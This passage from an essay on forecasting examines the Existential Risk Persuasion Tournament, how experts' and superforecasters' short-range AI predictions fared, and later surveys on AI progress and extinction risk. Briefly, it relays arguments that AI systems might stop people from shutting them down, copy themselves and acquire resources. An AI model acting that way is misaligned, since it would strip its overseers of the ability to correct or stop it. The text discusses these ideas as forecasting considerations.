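A forecasting tournament avoids this selection because people record their forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The nearest thing to a test on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams. They could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

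The table shows their median forecasts on AI, as reported by Hadshar, who wrote a summary with the institute. Extinction included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. The last row comes from a follow-up survey that only some participants answered.

| Event | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
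| Human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |

Among those who answered the follow-up survey, the superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled and the experts' tripled when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. The experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters', so doubts about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement.

Hadshar sorts the participants' arguments by whether they supported higher or lower forecasts, not by who made them. Since the superforecasters gave lower numbers, the arguments for low forecasts are probably a better guide to their reasoning. Some relied on past frequencies. Several teams noted that earlier forecasts of advanced AI had been too optimistic, and one wrote that, given the base rate, killing nearly everyone was very unlikely. Other arguments were about logistics. One team put the population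 of uncontacted tribes at about 10,000, and several doubted that an AI system would gain anything by hunting them down.

The arguments for high forecasts were mostly causal. AI systems might improve themselves, stop people from shutting them down, or use up resources that people need to survive, and developers might get only a few attempts at alignment. But the participants who made these forecasts also cited historical evidence that recent AI progress had been faster than predicted.

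The tournament therefore mixed base rates with causal reasoning. Whether an AI system would bother to hunt down remote tribes is a causal question, but both sides also used the history of AI forecasts. This led to reference class tennis, since each side could choose the forecasts that suited it. Sceptics could cite Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Their opponents could cite forecasts from the previous few years.

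Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's forecasts. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports their existing view when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

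About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the gap in the table might be smaller with a more typical group of AI researchers.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about language models' test scores, and the fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

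| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. For each of the four results, the experts' figure was about two to four times the superforecasters'. The results are far from independent, because much the same advances in language models produced all four. If they count as only one piece of evidence, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of two to four, rather than the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent results would give.

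Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, where the experts made larger errors. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

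Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster should still work out what the trend implies before adjusting it for a causal story.

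Forecasts of AI test scores for 2025 provide some support for that advice. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts were close on most tests but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores. Neither of these causal arguments was a good enough reason to depart from the trend.

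None of this shows who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about long-range risks.

### Later surveys

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI test scores. In a survey at the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing. The percentages make the gain look larger than it was, because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

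The next example depends on a larger set of problems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Experts surveyed in April and May 2026 predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a model from Anthropic reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

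Respondents to the same survey rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale of earlier changes. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it would match farming, and 11% that it would match the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave very similar figures. Both groups had raised their estimates since 2025, superforecasters by about twice as much. The superforecasters seem to have responded to the evidence about progress, though months of argument in 2022 had barely changed their views.

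Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, though only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

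AI's effects on work have been slower to match optimistic forecasts. Radiologists and taxi drivers are the best-known examples, and nine in ten of the executives in the survey described earlier had seen no effect on productivity or employment. AI researchers seem to expect a long delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The previous year's survey had put those dates 13 and 48 years later, so neither deserves much confidence. A forecaster can reasonably trust recent trends when predicting test scores but rely more on the history of older technologies when predicting adoption.

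Extinction has no similar trend to extend, and short-term evidence might help little. For its next study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. Karger says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the best question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 25.

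If an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, the sceptics would raise their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. This implies that they think such a conclusion is about ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not. But they gave only a 1% chance that an evaluator would reach this conclusion by 2030, and even then their estimate would remain far below the worried group's.

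Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly terrible outcome within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Test scores from the next few years cannot show which group is right about the timing of a danger that may be centuries away.

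Even surviving the century would be only weak evidence about which group forecast better. The tournament's median expert forecast gave humanity a 97% chance of avoiding extinction by AI, and the median superforecaster forecast gave 99.62%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. Extinction would favour the experts by about eight to one, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.
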